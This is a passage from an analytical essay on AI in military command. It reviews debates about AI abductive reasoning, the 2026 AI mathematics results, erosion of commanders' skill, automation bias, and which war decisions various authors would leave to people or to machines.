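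Hunter and Bowen say that war demands abduction, while machine learning relies on induction. Wilcox and Metcalf agree, and they define abduction as reasoning about problems without precedent. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who looked for a meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War and found none. If there is no pattern, they argue, software that learns from patterns has nothing to learn. They also quote the Duke of Wellington, who called the business of war "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Johnson similarly argues in *Automating the OODA* that decisions in complex and uncertain settings need much more than cheap data and inductive logic.

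Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle for AI commanders. A class of problems is undecidable if no single procedure can solve every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can imitate any computer program, so no procedure can always work out who will win from a given position. War has even fewer fixed rules than a card game. But this argument is weaker than it appears, because human generals cannot solve undecidable problems either. They use plans that are good enough, and software could do the same.

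Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, takes almost the opposite view from Wilcox and Metcalf, although he too writes for the Army War College. He thinks AI is "particularly valuable" for abduction. In his imaginary example, software detects that a group of enemy armoured vehicles is spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something such as air defences. They tell the software which radio signals and supply movements would support each idea, and it updates its analysis as reports arrive. The soldiers come up with the explanations, but the example shows how software could help a staff reason abductively even if Hunter and Bowen are right about how the software works.

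### What the mathematical results of 2026 change

In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. One found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

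These results are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat familiar patterns. Wilcox and Metcalf write that such models will "inhibit novel recommendations" by design, but software that could only repeat expert opinion would have been unlikely to find an answer that experts did not expect. Even if the systems only recombined known techniques, as a defender of this view could say, recombination can achieve much more than the argument allows, and much of generalship may consist of it too.

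People or software can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a system can try thousands of strange ideas, discard the failures and keep the one that works. Eurisko found its winning fleets in much the same way. There is no such test for a battle plan. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best available, and that a successful one may have rested on a false correlation. Simulators are only a partial substitute because they leave so much out.

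Feasibility is easier to check, and the best software did well at it in the Air Force's trials. Software cannot verify in advance how the enemy will react or whether the losses will be worth it. This is a better argument for human command than the one about induction, but commanders cannot verify those things either, so it does not show that a general would guess better than a machine. It does support keeping someone in charge who can notice that the guess was wrong and change course, and who will answer for the result.

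### Keeping the authority but losing the skill

Commanders may keep all their formal powers yet become less able to use them. Project Ploughshares calls one version of this "cognitive compression", in which people stay nominally in charge but work within limits that machines increasingly set. This happens gradually, as each new tool slightly narrows the commander's options or shortens the time to consider them.

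Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry more about skill. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp the truth of a confused situation quickly. The authors stress that officers develop this ability by practising independent judgement, so an officer who always starts from a machine's recommendation may never acquire it. Pfaff expects officers to stop assembling the picture of the battle and concentrate on judging what it means. That could deprive them of useful practice, because many officers learn where pictures go wrong by assembling them.

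Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that people readily defer to automation, citing research in which people accepted 60–80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. The West Point cadets, by contrast, seldom changed their answers after AI advice. The measures are not directly comparable, since a cadet who already agreed with the advice had nothing to change, but how often people defer clearly depends on the task and the people. The most important claim here is about what happens to an officer's skill over a career, and neither result shows that.

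They also warn about armies that all use the same few models. If three staffs each have a 10% chance of missing a feint, and they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If all three rely on one model, they could all miss it as often as one time in ten. The Relational Staff could have this weakness, because rival clusters of agents may share a blind spot if they run on the same underlying model. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest varying the models' settings and giving them different reference texts, which would help only if the blind spot came from those settings or texts.

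Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's third concern is that designers build political choices, such as how much weight to give friendly losses, into software where commanders cannot see them. A colonel might spend his career choosing among plans that the software had ranked, and become very good at it, without ever learning that somebody had set that weight at 0.9.

Even advocates of AI staffs accept some of this. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the military adage that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and admit that AI agents put the value of planning at risk. In American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen warns that users without the right training often use models as a substitute for critical thinking.

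But AI could give officers far more practice. A language model has already helped students at the Army's staff college play more turns of a wargame than usual. An officer who fights a hundred simulated battles a year may develop better judgement than one who fights three and spends a week preparing each. Armies have given up skills before without much harm, and few people would want gunners to go back to calculating every shot by hand. The skills to protect are those an officer needs to reject a bad plan or to carry on when the network fails.

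Most of the proposed remedies require few resources. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to write down their reasoning so that others can audit it, staffs to practise challenging the AI's advice, and headquarters to keep methods that work without computers. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to stop using AI whenever they no longer understand the plan, and to work by hand until they do. That is good advice for a peacetime exercise, but a staff under attack may not have time to follow it, so it would need to develop its understanding beforehand.

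### Who would decide what

The disagreements narrow when each decision is considered separately. INSS's *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, an article from the U.S. National Defense University, would keep people in the loop for decisions that commit a force and on the loop where speed matters. It adds a "near the loop" role, in which people keep adjusting the software's thresholds and intent. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* instead divides the question by level of war. It argues that armies should avoid machine-led decisions at the strategic level and allow them at lower levels only by deliberate choice.

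In the next table, "speed" refers to Lacey's position, "smaller staffs" to Jensen and Strohmeyer, "scarce judgement" to Goldfarb, Lindsay and King, and "human reasoning" to Hunter, Bowen, Wilcox and Metcalf. They do not all discuss every decision, so some entries, especially those on stopping a war, are inferences from their general arguments. All of them leave it to people to decide what losses are acceptable, but Lacey would have people decide this before the war, while the others leave room for a commander to change the decision during it.

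| Decision | Speed | Smaller staffs | Scarce judgement | Human reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to war | People, except in reply to an attack | People | People | People |
| War aims | People, in advance | People | People | People |
| Acceptable losses | People, in the written intent | The commander | People, with more depending on their answer | The commander |
| Choice of plan | Machines | The commander, from the agents' options | People, unless the data are good and the goal is clear | The commander, after the staff has thought the problem through |
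| Target approval | Machines | People, helped by agents | People, except perhaps in routine cases such as missile defence | People |
| Replanning during the fighting | Machines | Agents revise and the commander steers | Software for narrow tasks, people for the rest | The commander and subordinate officers |
| Stopping | Machines, following rules written in advance | People | People | People |
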